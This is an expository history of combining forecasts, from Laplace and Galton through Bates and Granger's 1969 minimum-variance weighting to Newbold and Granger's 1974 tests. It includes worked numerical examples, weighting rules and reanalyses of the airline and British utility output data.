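# A history of combining forecasts and neural network predictions, from Bates and Granger (1969) to Hansen and Salamon (1990)

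## What does combining predictions mean, and what was known before 1969?

Forecast combination means combining several forecasts of the same quantity into one, usually as a weighted average. A treasury official with four predictions of next year's inflation can pick the one she trusts most or average all four. The average is often more accurate than a typical member of the set, and sometimes more accurate than all of them. Economists and statisticians usually date the subject from 1969, when John Bates and Clive Granger published "The Combination of Forecasts" in a British journal of operational research. Twenty years later, Clemen (1989) listed more than 200 works on the subject in *Combining forecasts*. Combining neural networks, which are computer models that learn a task from examples, has a parallel history. Researchers train several networks on one task, combine their outputs, and call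 the set an ensemble. Lars Kai Hansen and Peter Salamon made the most influential early argument for doing so in a 1990 paper.

People were combining predictions before Bates and Granger's 1969 paper. Laplace had a correct formula for combining two estimates by 1818, and businesses pooled their managers' guesses without a formula. But before 1969, forecasters had no general published method for weighting competing forecasts by their past errors.

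### Errors that cancel

A forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. Suppose two forecasters, A and B, predict a monthly passenger count in thousands, and a third person averages their forecasts.

| Month | Actual | A | A's error | B | B's error | Average | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 97 | 3 | 102 | −2 | 99.5 | 0.5 |
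| 2 | 104 | 105 | −1 | 100 | 4 | 102.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 98 | 101 | −3 | 96 | 2 | 98.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 102 | 101 | 1 | 106 | −4 | 103.5 | −1.5 |

Most of the forecasting literature measures accuracy by the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared errors. A's mean squared error is (9 + 1 + 9 + 1)/4 = 5, and B's is 10. The average of the two forecasts has a mean squared error of 1.25, a quarter of A's, even though half the weight is on B, the less accurate forecaster.

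Bias is the average error. A's errors add up to zero and so do B's, so both forecasts are unbiased. The error variance is the average squared distance of the errors from their mean, and the mean squared error is the error variance plus the square of the bias. For an unbiased forecast, the two are equal. If A's forecast had been two thousand lower every month, its error variance would still be 5, but its mean squared error would be 5 + 2² = 9.

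The average does so well here because A and B miss on opposite sides every month. Error correlation measures this on a scale from −1 to 1. For unbiased forecasts, it is the average of the monthly products of the two errors (−5 in the table) divided by the square root of the product of the two variances, which gives −0.71. If every one of B's errors had the opposite sign, B would be just as accurate but would miss on the same side as A. The correlation would then be +0.71, and the half-and-half average would have a mean squared error of 6.25, worse than A alone. With those numbers, giving B any weight would increase the mean squared error.

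The simple average gives the two forecasts equal weight. More generally, a weighted average gives A a weight w and B a weight 1 − w. Because the weights add up to one, the combination is unbiased if both forecasts are. In the original table, weights of 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B reduce the mean squared error to 1, the lowest possible with weights that add up to one. These are called the minimum-variance weights. They are easy to find once the errors are known, but a forecaster has to choose weights for future months. Bates and Granger offered a formula for doing this and several ways of estimating its inputs.

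### Laplace's two estimates

In *Premier supplément. Sur l'application du calcul des probabilités a la philosophie naturelle*, written in 1816, the French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace considered how to combine several values of the same quantity, each from a separate set of observations. He gave each value a "weight" that is larger when big errors are less probable. In modern terms, the weight is proportional to one divided by the error variance. The best mean is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight, divided by the sum of the weights. Laplace compared this calculation to finding a centre of gravity. The weight of the mean is the sum of the separate weights. If A and B had made uncorrelated errors with variances of 5 and 10, Laplace's rule would have given them weights of two thirds and one third, and the combination would have had an error variance of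 3.3.

So error-based weighting, which gives more weight to sources with smaller errors, is about 150 years older than the forecasting literature. The 1816 rule suits results from separate sets of observations, but two forecasts of the same month's traffic usually use much of the same data, so their errors are seldom independent.

Two years later, in a supplement on land surveying, *Deuxième supplément. Application du calcul des probabilités aux opérations géodésiques*, Laplace compared two estimates made from exactly the same observations. The least-squares estimate minimizes the sum of squared discrepancies. The other, from what he called the method of situation, minimizes the sum of absolute discrepancies and is the median when all observations count equally. Which is better depends on how the errors of single observations are distributed. If they follow the normal, bell-shaped law, the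 median has only 2/π, or about 64%, of the weight of the least-squares estimate. If most errors are very close to zero but a few are large, the median can be the better estimate.

He then asked whether the two together could beat either alone. His answer was to start from the least-squares value and move it a fraction c of the way towards the median, which amounts to a weighted average with weights 1 − c and c. In modern notation,

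c = 2f(2f − m/v) / (4f² − 4fm/v + 1/v)

where f is the height of the error curve at zero, m the average absolute error of an observation and v the error variance. Rewritten in terms of the variances and correlation of the two estimates, this is the formula that Bates and Granger would publish for two forecasts. Under the normal law 2f equals m/v, so c is zero: least squares is already the best one can do, and mixing in the median adds nothing. Under a two-sided exponential law, with its sharp peak and long tails, c comes out at one and the median takes all the weight. Most other laws leave room for a gain.

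Laplace nevertheless judged that ignorance of the error law "renders this correction impractical". He knew how to estimate v from the discrepancies left after fitting, but f depends on the exact shape of the curve near zero. Unlike a surveyor, who never learns the true length of the arc, a forecaster later learns the true figure and can calculate the variances and correlation of both methods' errors from the record without knowing the error law.

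### The ox and the lifted weights

The best-known early case of averaging is Francis Galton's study of a contest at a West of England livestock show, where visitors paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. It involved no theory of how to weight the guesses. Galton, a statistician and anthropologist, borrowed the entry cards, threw out 13 that were defective or illegible, and kept 787. He thought of the guesses as votes, an approach to group judgment with roots in Condorcet's eighteenth-century work on juries. He therefore preferred the median, which a majority could not reject as too high or too low. *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) gave the median as 1,207 lb and the true weight as 1,198 lb, an error of 9 lb, or 0.8%.

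All three figures are slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the worksheets at University College London. The organiser's letter puts the dressed ox at 10 hundredweight, 2 quarters and 21 pounds, which is 1,197 lb. The median of the 787 guesses, the 394th in order, is 1,208 lb. The median was therefore 11 lb too high, as Galton had told his nephew in a letter. In his draft he miscopied the ox's weight as 1,198, so the subtraction did not work, and the repair changed the final 8 of 1,208 instead of the final 8 of 1,198.

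Galton gave the mean only because readers asked for it. Two weeks after the article, a correspondent named Hooker wrote to *Nature* that he would have liked the arithmetic mean, which he estimated from Galton's table at about 1,196 lb. The physicist Oliver Lodge wanted both an average and a weighted mean, according to the archive entry for his letters, *Lodge, Sir Oliver Joseph* (1907). Galton replied to Hooker that the mean was 1,197 lb, but did not mention that this was closer than his median. The mean exactly matches the correct weight. Wallis thinks Bates and Granger would very likely have cited the case if they had known about it.

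The guesses had a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 62 lb. If 787 people guess independently and without bias, their mean will typically miss by about 2 lb, so hitting the exact pound took only a little luck. It is more surprising that the crowd had almost no common bias, because averaging reduces scatter but does not remove an error that all the guesses share. Nobody could have given Lodge a mean weighted by past accuracy, since there was only one ox and no record of how these visitors had guessed before. One contestant guessed exactly 1,197 lb, but nobody could have picked out that card in advance.

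Psychologists began studying group judgment in the 1920s, and at first they mistook a statistical effect of averaging for a property of groups. In a study reported in 1924, Kate Gordon had people lift objects and order them by weight, then averaged their orderings. According to Clemen, the averaged order matched the true one better than the average member's did, and at least as well as the best member's. J. R. Stroop objected in 1932 that this result followed from the arithmetic of averaging ratings and then calculating correlations. Gordon answered him in 1935, M. G. Preston supported the objection in 1938 with a card-sorting demonstration, and Hans Eysenck reached a conclusion similar to Stroop's in 1939 from the theory of mental tests. By the time Robert Zajonc reviewed the exchange in 1962, the statistical explanation had prevailed.

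A simple model makes the objection concrete. Let each judgment be the truth plus an independent random error, and let a single judge's ratings correlate r with the truth. The average of n such judges then correlates

r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r²)

with the truth. If r is 0.4, ten judges averaged together reach 0.81 and fifty reach 0.95. The judges need never meet, and one person's repeated attempts would do as well, provided that the errors were independent each time.

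Gordon's result came to be called an "artifact", which can mislead, because the averaged order really was more accurate. After the debate, the explanation left was that errors cancel, not that a group has some special power of judgment, and cancellation is all that combining forecasts needs. Gordon's critics understood this mechanism, but they were arguing about psychology and had no reason to ask how much weight each judge should get.

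Some early studies of real forecasts also found that combining predictions improved accuracy. Clemen lists a wartime study in which soldiers predicted when hostilities with Germany and Japan would end, and the combined dates were substantially more accurate than the individual ones. In a 1963 weather experiment, the average of two forecasters' probabilities was more accurate than either forecaster's own. But in 1954 R. C. Schmitt combined two methods of forecasting city populations and found that the combination did not improve on the better method. Businesses also routinely pooled opinions. Sung (2015), in *On the evolution of the forecast combinations and the pooling ideas*, quotes a 1963 management guide that ranked pooling executives' views among the oldest and simplest ways to forecast sales.

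### Formulas that forecasters overlooked

Statisticians had gone further than any of these practitioners. In 1936 Edgerton and Kolbe derived "optimal" weights for several measures of the same thing by minimizing the squared differences between the measures after putting them on a common scale. In 1938 Horst chose weights that spread the individuals in a population as far apart as possible. These weights were of limited use to a forecaster because neither criterion involved a comparison with a true value, and estimates can agree closely and all be wrong.

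Max Halperin's paper of 1961 was much closer. He worked out how to combine unbiased estimates to minimize squared error, and he allowed the estimates to be correlated. In 1965 Seymour Geisser followed with a Bayesian version, which gives a full probability distribution for the unknown quantity. Clemen concludes that those writing about combining forecasts in the early 1970s appear not to have known this work. The oversight is understandable, because Halperin wrote for statisticians about estimating a single fixed parameter. Forecasters, who have a new target every month and a growing record of past errors, would have had to realize that they could use those errors to estimate the variances and correlations that Halperin's method required.

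The algebra also existed in finance. In 1952 Harry Markowitz showed how to calculate the variance of a portfolio from the variances and covariances of its assets (a covariance is the correlation before scaling, the −5 in the example above). Replacing asset returns with forecast errors and minimizing the variance, with weights that add up to one, gives the same weights. Sung suggests that Granger may have borrowed from Markowitz. The matching weights are weak evidence for that, since anyone who minimizes the variance of a weighted sum under that constraint gets the same formula.

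### The direct forerunners

Granger named a different starting point, a 1963 article by the statistician George Barnard that contained two sets of forecasts of the world's monthly airline passenger miles. Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, identifies the methods as a Box-Jenkins model, which predicts a series from its own past values and past errors, and exponential smoothing, which averages past observations and gives older ones progressively less weight. The simple average of the two forecasts had a smaller error variance than either. Granger later said that he and Bates "just developed the idea". Their article, which Ghysels, Swanson and Watson (2010) reprinted as *The Combination of Forecasts*, also used airline data.

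Barnard's example shows that averaging forecasts can help, but it doesn't provide a general method. It covers one series and one fixed weighting, so it doesn't show whether 70:30 would have done better than 50:50, or when averaging would fail, as it does in the flipped version of A and B. Wallis (2011) makes the same distinction in *Combining Forecasts*, crediting Barnard with an empirical example and Bates and Granger with the first general analysis.

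Crane and Crotty (1967) did estimate the weights from data. Their two-stage model first produced an exponential-smoothing forecast, then used it in a multiple regression alongside other variables that might explain the series. (A regression finds the coefficients that fit past outcomes with the smallest squared error.) According to Sung, they combined the two methods because smoothing adapts quickly to changes in a series but ignores outside causes and misses major turns in the trend, while regression can include those causes. The model re-estimated its coefficients as new figures arrived, and banks used it to forecast demand deposits, the money that customers can withdraw at any time. It anticipated the regression methods of the 1980s, but it combined one forecast with raw explanatory variables. It gave no formula for combining two finished forecasts from different sources without the data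 behind them, and it did not explain how the correlation between their errors affects the gain from combining them.

In a 1967 appraisal of short-term economic forecasts for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Victor Zarnowitz compared individual forecasts of gross national product, a measure of a country's total output, with their average, and noted that the average was superior. His three-page discussion covers only equal weights and offers no theory. Since 1968, a business outlook survey run by the bureau and the American Statistical Association has regularly published averages of this kind as composite forecasts.

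Of the earlier work, D. J. Reid's came nearest to Bates and Granger's. In 1968 he combined three estimates of Britain's gross domestic product, using the variances and covariances of their errors to find the weights, adding up to one, that gave the smallest error variance. This applied the full minimum-variance idea to real economic data a year before Bates and Granger, but Clemen notes that Reid calculated the weights for his case without deriving general expressions for them. Reid's doctoral thesis at Nottingham, finished in 1969, supplied the mathematics for more than two forecasts and tested it on a number of economic series whose behaviour shifted over time. Some combinations brought small improvements, but often the combination did worse than the best single forecast. Reid's general treatment appeared in the seventh chapter of his thesis, while Bates and Granger published theirs in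 a journal the same year.

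## How did Bates and Granger weight two forecasts, and what did they find?

Clive Granger, an econometrician who later won a Nobel prize, took up forecasting in 1968 after reading an advance copy of George Box and Gwilym Jenkins's book on time series, according to Wallis, who cites Granger's Nobel autobiography. Granger's article with John Bates appeared a year later. They began by observing that most statisticians and businessmen who have two forecasts of the same event try to find out which is better, then use that one and discard the other. Bates and Granger saw some merit in this when the aim is analysis, but they thought it unwise for anyone who wants the best possible forecast, because the discarded forecast nearly always contains some useful independent information.

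In their introduction, which Ghysels and colleagues reprint, Bates and Granger say that one forecast can be independent of another in two ways. It may use variables that the other leaves out, or it may use the same variables but assume a different form of relationship between them, such as a curve instead of a straight line. They warned that combining forecasts that differ in form does not always beat the better forecast. They tested combination on two methods of forecasting airline traffic in one example, and on two trend lines fitted to the same series in another.

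### The minimum-variance weight

Take two unbiased forecasts, A and B. Let a and b be the standard deviations of their errors, and r the error correlation. The combination gives A a weight w and B a weight 1 − w, so its error is w times A's error plus 1 − w times B's error. Squaring that sum and averaging over many periods gives the error variance of the combination:

w²a² + (1 − w)²b² + 2w(1 − w)rab

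Each forecast's error variance is multiplied by the square of its weight, which is a quarter when the weights are equal. The remaining term contains rab, the covariance of the two errors, which is negative if one forecast tends to be too high when the other is too low.

Plotted against w, this expression is a U-shaped curve with a single lowest point. The slope there is zero:

2wa² − 2(1 − w)b² + 2(1 − 2w)rab = 0

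Solving for w gives the minimum-variance weight on A:

w = (b² − rab) / (a² + b² − 2rab)

B gets the rest, which is (a² − rab) / (a² + b² − 2rab). Putting these weights back into the variance gives, as Clements sets out,

a²b²(1 − r²) / (a² + b² − 2rab)

The denominator is the variance of the gap between the two forecasts. It is positive unless the forecasts are always identical, so the flat point is a minimum. For the two passenger forecasters with variances of 5 and 10 and a covariance of −5, the formula gives A a weight of (10 + 5) / (5 + 10 + 10) = 0.6 and a combined variance of 25/25 = 1, as found earlier. If the errors are uncorrelated, rab is zero and the weights are the same as Laplace's.

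The combined forecast can also be written as A's forecast plus the weight on B times the gap between B and A, which the forecaster knows before the outcome. If the actual value tends to be above A whenever B is above A, then A's forecast should move some way towards B. The minimum-variance weight on B is the slope of the line that best predicts A's error from the gap. Granger and Ramanathan turned this equivalence into a method of estimating the weights in 1984.

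Could the combination be worse than the better forecast? Not at these weights. Using A alone means setting w to 1, and using B alone means setting it to 0. Both are points on the curve, so its lowest point cannot be above either. In the lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts*, from Southern Methodist University, this theorem has the title "Diversification Pays" and the proof is a classroom exercise. One way to do the exercise is to subtract the minimum from A's variance, which leaves

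a²(a − rb)² / (a² + b² − 2rab)

This difference can't be negative, so the combined variance never exceeds a². Swapping a and b shows that it never exceeds b² either.

If A is the more accurate forecast, the gain is zero only when r equals a/b. At that correlation, A's errors have no linear relation to the gap between the forecasts, so B's disagreement with A is just noise. This would happen if B's author copied A's forecast and added a random number to it. More generally, Wallis explains that combining gains nothing when one forecast is already optimal, since its weight is then 1 and the other's is 0.

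If two forecasts have the same error variance a² and their errors have correlation r, each gets a weight of one half whatever the value of r, and the combined forecast has error variance a²(1 + r)/2. This is 60% of the original variance when r is 0.2 and 90% when r is 0.8. Combining gives no gain only when the errors are perfectly correlated, and it would give a perfect forecast if the errors always cancelled.

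### An example with standard deviations of 2 and 3

If forecast A's errors have a standard deviation of 2 and B's have a standard deviation of 3, the variances are 4 and 9. With an error correlation of 0.2, the covariance is 0.2 × 2 × 3 = 1.2. B's weight is then (4 − 1.2) / (4 + 9 − 2.4), or 0.26, and the combined forecast has an error variance of 3.26. That is nearly a fifth lower than A's variance, even though B's variance is more than twice A's.

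If the correlation rises to 0.8, the covariance is 4.8, which is more than A's variance. B's weight becomes (4 − 4.8) / (4 + 9 − 9.6) = −0.24, and A's becomes 1.24.

| Error correlation | Best weight on B | Variance at the best weight | Variance of the simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.37 | 1.42 | 1.75 |
| 0 | 0.31 | 2.77 | 3.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 3.26 | 3.85 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 4.00 | 5.25 |
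| 0.8 | −0.24 | 3.81 | 5.65 |
| 0.95 | −1.06 | 2.19 | 6.10 |

B's weight can be negative because the gap between the forecasts suggests which way A is wrong. At a correlation of 0.8, B makes much the same mistakes as A, but bigger. When B is above A, both are probably too high, so the best combination moves A's forecast away from B. B's weight is zero when the correlation is two thirds, which is a/b, and negative when it is higher.

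The simple average does much worse as the correlation rises. With these standard deviations it beats A only if the correlation is below 0.25. At 0.8 its variance is 5.65, about 40% higher than A's alone. So the guarantee that combining cannot hurt holds only for the minimum-variance weights.

It also does not extend to minimum-variance weights that the forecaster has estimated wrongly. In the last row of the table, the two forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.95, and weights of 2.06 on A and −1.06 on B give a variance of 2.19. If the true correlation is 0.8, those weights give a variance of 6.14, which is far worse than using A alone. The weights are most sensitive to the estimated correlation when the correlation is high, as it often is between forecasts from overlapping data.

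### The same problem in a portfolio

The same formulas solve Markowitz's portfolio problem for two shares, where a and b are the standard deviations of their returns, r is the correlation between the returns, and w is the fraction of the investor's money in one of them. A negative weight is a short sale, in which the investor borrows one of the shares, sells it and puts the proceeds into the other.

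Sung emphasizes that, in that theory, an asset's own risk matters less than what it adds to the variance of the whole holding. The same applies to forecasts. In the example, B has a variance of 9 but still deserves a quarter of the weight when its errors are largely unrelated to A's. Investors also try to spread their money over industries with different economic characteristics, and forecasters can similarly look for sources with different information.

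The two problems differ in the role of the mean. Investors want a high return as well as a low variance, and they usually have to accept more variance to get a higher return. Unbiased forecasts all have an average error of zero, so a forecaster can simply minimize the variance. This simplification doesn't hold if the forecasts are biased, as both were in the output example.

### Five rules for estimating the weight

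This all assumes that a, b and r are known. In practice, a forecaster has to estimate them from past errors, often only a few, and the next year may differ from the last.

Bates and Granger wanted a rule for choosing the weight to have three properties. If the relative accuracy of the two forecasts is stable, the weight should on average approach its best value as the number of forecasts grows. If one forecast has a lasting change in accuracy, the weight should adapt quickly. The weight should also stay close to its best value. If that value is 0.4, a weight that alternates between 0 and 0.8 has the right average but is never close to 0.4. No rule can fully achieve both speed and steadiness, because a rule that uses only recent errors adapts quickly but also reacts to chance.

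Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, credit the 1969 paper with five rules. They write the rules for any number of forecasts, so the originals may differ in detail. For two forecasts, A and B, the rules need only three sums over the most recent v periods: P, the sum of A's squared errors; Q, the sum of B's squared errors; and C, the sum of the products of the two errors. The discounted rules instead use the whole record and multiply each term from period t by γᵗ, with γ at least 1, to give the sums P′, Q′ and C′.

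| Rule | Weight on A | Error correlation | Old errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | Q / (P + Q) | ignored | drop out after v periods |
| Window with covariance | (Q − C) / (P + Q − 2C) | estimated | drop out after v periods |
| Smoothed window | α × previous weight + (1 − α) × Q / (P + Q) | ignored | fade gradually |
| Discounted | Q′ / (P′ + Q′) | ignored | count less with age |
| Discounted with covariance | (Q′ − C′) / (P′ + Q′ − 2C′) | estimated | count less with age |

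The window rule is Laplace's weighting with sums of recent squared errors in place of known variances. The smoothed version moves part of the way from last period's weight to the new one. If α is 0.5, it moves halfway, and as α approaches 1, it hardly moves. Discounting gives older errors less weight but never drops them. If γ is 1.25, each month's errors count 80% as much as the next month's, and if γ is 1, all months count equally. The covariance versions put estimated variances and covariances into the minimum-variance formula.

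The first weight has to be a guess because there are no errors before the first outcome. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Quantitative methods in finance*, starts the window rule at one half and bases later weights on the last six errors, or on fewer until six exist. One half also suits the other rules as a starting weight. In the smoothed rule, the initial guess still affects later weights, but with an α of 0.5 its share of the weight is below 2% after six periods.

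The covariance rules give poor weights when the record of past errors is short. After a single period, the formula gives the weights that would have made that period's combined error zero. If the errors were 18 for A and 22 for B, those weights are 5.5 on A and −4.5 on B. If the two errors were equal, the formula divides by zero.

Ignoring the correlation can also increase the combined forecast's error variance. As the record grows, the window and discounted rules approach b² / (a² + b²), which is the minimum-variance weight only when the errors are uncorrelated or the forecasts equally accurate. In the example with standard deviations of 2 and 3, the increase is small at a correlation of 0.2, from 3.26 to 3.28. At 0.8 the variance is 4.81, which is worse than using A alone. However, the weights always stay between 0 and 1, so no forecast can receive an extreme weight. According to Wang and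 colleagues, Bates and Granger argued that forecasters often estimate the correlation poorly and should leave it out, and Newbold and Granger's larger tests in 1974 supported them.

### Airline passengers in 1953

For the main test, Bates and Granger used Barnard's two sets of monthly airline forecasts, one from Robert Brown's version of exponential smoothing and the other from the Box-Jenkins method. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reproduces Bates and Granger's table of errors for 1953. A positive error means that the forecast was too low.

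| Month | Brown | Box-Jenkins | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| February | 6 | −10 | −2 |
| March | 18 | 24 | 21 |
| April | 18 | 22 | 20 |
| May | 3 | −9 | −3 |
| June | −17 | −22 | −19.5 |
| July | −24 | 10 | −7 |
| August | −16 | 2 | −7 |
| September | −12 | −11 | −11.5 |
| October | −9 | −10 | −9.5 |
| November | −12 | −12 | −12 |
| December | −13 | −7 | −10 |
| Mean squared error | 196 | 188 | 150 |

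The average had a mean squared error 20% lower than that of Box-Jenkins, the better of the two forecasts. One forecast was too high and the other too low in only five of the twelve months. Averaging helped most in July, when it reduced errors of 24 and 10 in opposite directions to an error of 7. In March and April, both forecasts were far too low, so averaging could not cancel their errors.

Bates and Granger labelled the bottom row "variance of errors", but the figures are mean squared errors and include some bias. Brown's forecasts were on average 4.75 too high and Box-Jenkins's 2.17 too high. With those averages removed, the variance is about 174 for Brown's method and 183 for Box-Jenkins, so Brown's does better. A forecaster following the older practice of choosing the single best method would have had little basis for the choice.

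Bates and Granger's main conclusion was that a combined set of forecasts can have a lower mean squared error than either original set. They also compared methods of deriving the weights from past errors. The table below illustrates such a comparison for 1953, using new calculations from the printed monthly errors, not their published results. All the methods start in January with equal weights. The window is six months, α is 0.5 and γ is 1.25.

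| Rule | Mean squared error, 1953 | Weight on Brown in July |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 150 | 0.50 |
| Window | 149 | 0.64 |
| Smoothed window | 149 | 0.64 |
| Discounted | 148 | 0.64 |
| Window with covariance | 220 | 1.26 |
| Discounted with covariance | 251 | 1.42 |

The rules that ignore the correlation barely differ from the simple average. With all twelve months of errors known in advance, the best fixed weight on the Brown forecast would have been 0.47, giving a mean squared error of 149.9. Equal weights, which require no estimation, were therefore very nearly the best fixed weights that year.

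The covariance rules did worse than either forecast on its own, and much of their error came from July. In the first half of the year, Brown's errors were smaller than Box-Jenkins's, and the correlation between them was 0.85. The formula therefore gives Brown a weight above 1 and Box-Jenkins a negative weight, as in the example above. In July, Brown's forecast was 24 too high and Box-Jenkins's was 10 too low. The window rule with covariance combined them into a forecast 33 too high, and that miss made up about 40% of the rule's squared error for the year. Keeping the weights between 0 and 1 would have reduced the two figures to 178 and 176, still well above the figure for the simple average.

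The correlation in the second half of the year was only 0.22. Either the relationship between the two methods had changed or six months was too short to measure it. Both explanations support Bates and Granger's advice to ignore the correlation, though one year of one series can't show how the rules rank in general. The window length also matters. A one-month window gives a mean squared error of 140, because a method that did badly in one month often did badly in the next.

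Liu and Vasnev's reanalysis examines that persistence. The errors of the simple average come in runs, large and positive in the spring and then negative for the rest of the year. The correlation between one month's error and the next is about 0.54. Liu and Vasnev therefore added half of the previous month's combined error to each new combined forecast. This reduced the mean squared error from 150 to 103, or by 31%, a bigger improvement than the one from combining. They chose one half for simplicity, but they already knew how these errors had turned out, so the result somewhat overstates the benefit of the correction. Still, both forecasting methods were slow to adjust to recent errors, and averaging them left most of that shared weakness in place.

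### The output of gas, electricity and water

Bates and Granger's other example uses two forecasts that differ only in form. The data are an index of output for Britain's gas, electricity and water industries, which rose from 58 in 1948 to 145 in 1965. One forecast extends a straight line fitted to the index, so it assumes that output grows by the same amount every year. The other extends a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the index, so it assumes that output grows by the same percentage every year. The forecasts start in 1950, and each uses only data up to the year before.

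Both forecasters have the same information, the index itself. Wallis quotes Granger's 1989 comment that in such cases both forecasts "clearly had to be suboptimal" for a combination to beat them. A forecaster who had found the right trend would have gained nothing by combining it with a wrong one.

Hendry and Clements (2002), in *Pooling of Forecasts*, recalculated the example from the original series and found small differences from the 1969 figures, probably because of rounding. Over the 16 years, the squared errors sum to 263.3 for the linear trend and 84.4 for the exponential trend. A combination with weights of 0.16 on the linear trend and 0.84 on the exponential has a sum of 78.8, about 7% less than the exponential alone, so including the linear trend helped even though its squared error was about three times as large. Equal weights would have given about 110, so the simple average,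 which did so well for airline passengers, would have been less accurate here than the exponential trend alone.

Hendry and Clements asked where the 7% came from. The linear forecasts were too low by 2.1 points on average, and by 6 to 9 points in each of the last four years, when output grew much faster than a linear trend. The exponential forecasts were too high by 1.1 points on average, and by 4.8 in 1959. Because the biases ran in opposite directions, mixing a little of the linear forecast into the exponential one brought the average error closer to zero. The derivation of the minimum-variance weight assumes unbiased forecasts, but both of these were biased.

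A forecaster can deal with bias more directly. Hendry and Clements added the average of the exponential trend's errors from earlier years to each new forecast. This reduced the sum of squared errors to 77.0, slightly less than the combination's 78.8, without using the linear trend. That difference is too small to mean much by itself. Their stronger result is that after they corrected both forecasts this way, every mixture with positive weights on both did worse than the corrected exponential trend alone. The best weight on the corrected linear trend was −0.22.

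They improved the forecasts further by differencing, or predicting the change from last year's actual figure instead of the level of the index. The linear trend's sum of squared errors fell from 263.3 to 73.9 and the exponential trend's to 59.0, lower than any combination of the two. This is somewhat like Liu and Vasnev's correction to the airline forecasts, because in both cases reacting to the latest error helped more than averaging two methods that react slowly.

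Hendry and Clements also pointed out that nobody could have used the combination at the time. Choosing 0.16 as the weight on the linear trend required knowing all 16 errors in advance. In their table, the linear trend was the better forecast up to 1961, with squared errors summing to about 34 against 73 for the exponential. The minimum-variance formula, applied to the record up to that year, would have given the linear trend a weight of about 0.76 instead of 0.16. Over the next four years, the linear trend missed by 7.0, 8.8, 6.1 and 8.0 points.

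The fair comparison is therefore with rules that a forecaster could have followed year by year. Hendry and Clements acknowledge that Bates and Granger had shown that weights that vary in this way did better than a fixed weight. The window rule can be run on the published errors, again starting from equal weights. The sums for the window rule and the simple average are new calculations, and the other sums are Hendry and Clements's.

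| Forecast of the output index | Sum of squared errors, 1950–65 | Usable at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear trend | 263.3 | yes |
| Exponential trend | 84.4 | yes |
| Simple average | 110 | yes |
| Fixed weights of 0.16 and 0.84 | 78.8 | no |
| Exponential trend, corrected for past bias | 77.0 | yes |
| Exponential trend, differenced | 59.0 | yes |
| Window rule, last six years' errors | 102 | yes |
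| Window rule, last two years' errors | 57 | yes |
| Window rule, last year's error only | 46 | yes |

With a one-year memory, the window rule beats everything else in the table. In the late 1950s, when the exponential forecasts were too high, it put almost all the weight on the linear trend. In 1962, after one bad year for the linear trend, it moved most of the weight back to the exponential trend. This is the quick adaptation that Bates and Granger had asked for. It somewhat weakens Hendry and Clements's reply, which deals mainly with a fixed weight. But a forecaster in 1950 could not have known that one year was the right length of memory. With a six-year memory, which sounds more prudent, the rule kept three quarters of the weight on the linear trend in 1962 and did worse over the whole period than the exponential trend alone.

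## Why did plain averages so often match or beat estimated weights?

In Bates and Granger's airline data, equal weights were almost exactly the best fixed weights. Over the next two decades, forecasters compared equal and estimated weights on many more series, and the simple average was repeatedly the most accurate method or close to it. Error-based weights that ignored correlation came closest to matching it and sometimes did slightly better. The full minimum-variance weights, which are optimal when the variances and correlations are known, often did worse than both.

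### Weights for any number of forecasts

Bates and Granger combined two forecasts at a time. Reid's thesis had covered larger sets in 1969, and in 1974 Paul Newbold and Granger extended the published method to any number. Wang and colleagues give their formula in matrix form. Put the error variances and covariances of n forecasts in a square table, Σ, with the variances on the diagonal and the covariance of forecasts i and j in row i, column j. The minimum-variance weights are

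w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1′Σ⁻¹1)

where 1 is a column of n ones, 1′ is the same column laid out as a row, and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of Σ. The top of the fraction contains the sum of each row of the inverse. The bottom is the total of those sums, and dividing by it makes the weights add up to one. The combined forecast then has an error variance of 1 / (1′Σ⁻¹1).

At the best weights, every forecast's error has the same covariance with the combined error. Otherwise, moving a little weight from a forecast with a higher covariance to one with a lower covariance would reduce the combined variance. This means that all entries of Σw are equal, and solving for w gives the formula.

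Suppose three forecasts, A, B and C, all have an error variance of 4. A and B use much the same data, so their errors have a covariance of 3, while C's errors have a covariance of 1 with each of theirs. The formula gives A and B weights of 3/11 each and C a weight of 5/11. C is no more accurate than the others, but it gets nearly half the weight because A and B largely repeat each other. With these weights, the combined forecast has an error variance of 2.36. The simple average has an error variance of 2.44, only 3% higher.

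Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, proves that equal weights are optimal whenever every row of Σ has the same sum. The row sums in the example are fairly close, at 8, 8 and 6. Equal variances and equal correlations together satisfy the condition, as do many other patterns, including some with four or more forecasts whose correlations differ.

To use the formula, a forecaster has to estimate n variances and n(n − 1)/2 covariances. That makes 10 numbers for four forecasts, 21 for six and 55 for ten, and ten years of quarterly forecasts give only 40 errors for each forecaster. If the record has fewer periods than there are forecasts, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse and the formula gives no answer. With a longer record it does give an answer, but if two of the forecasts are much alike, the weights depend on small differences between large and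 similar numbers, and a modest error in a covariance can turn a positive weight into a negative one.

Clemen lists several studies of how unreliable estimated weights can be. J. P. Dickinson studied the sampling distribution of the weights in 1973 and concluded that they might be too unreliable for the method to be of much practical use. Derek Bunn and I. Topping simulated pairs of forecasts in 1984. When there were fewer than 30 past errors, and the errors were positively correlated with roughly equal variances, assuming zero correlation gave better forecasts than estimating the correlation. H. Kang found in 1986, using both simulated and economic data, that estimated weights could be very unstable, and recommended the simple average.

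### Newbold and Granger, and the statisticians' objection

Newbold and Granger published the first large test in 1974. They forecast a collection of economic series by several time-series methods, which predict a series only from its own past, and then combined the forecasts in several ways. Weighted averages that used estimated correlations performed poorly. Newbold and Granger advised forecasters to set the weights from the relative accuracy of the forecasts and ignore the correlations, as Bates and Granger had.

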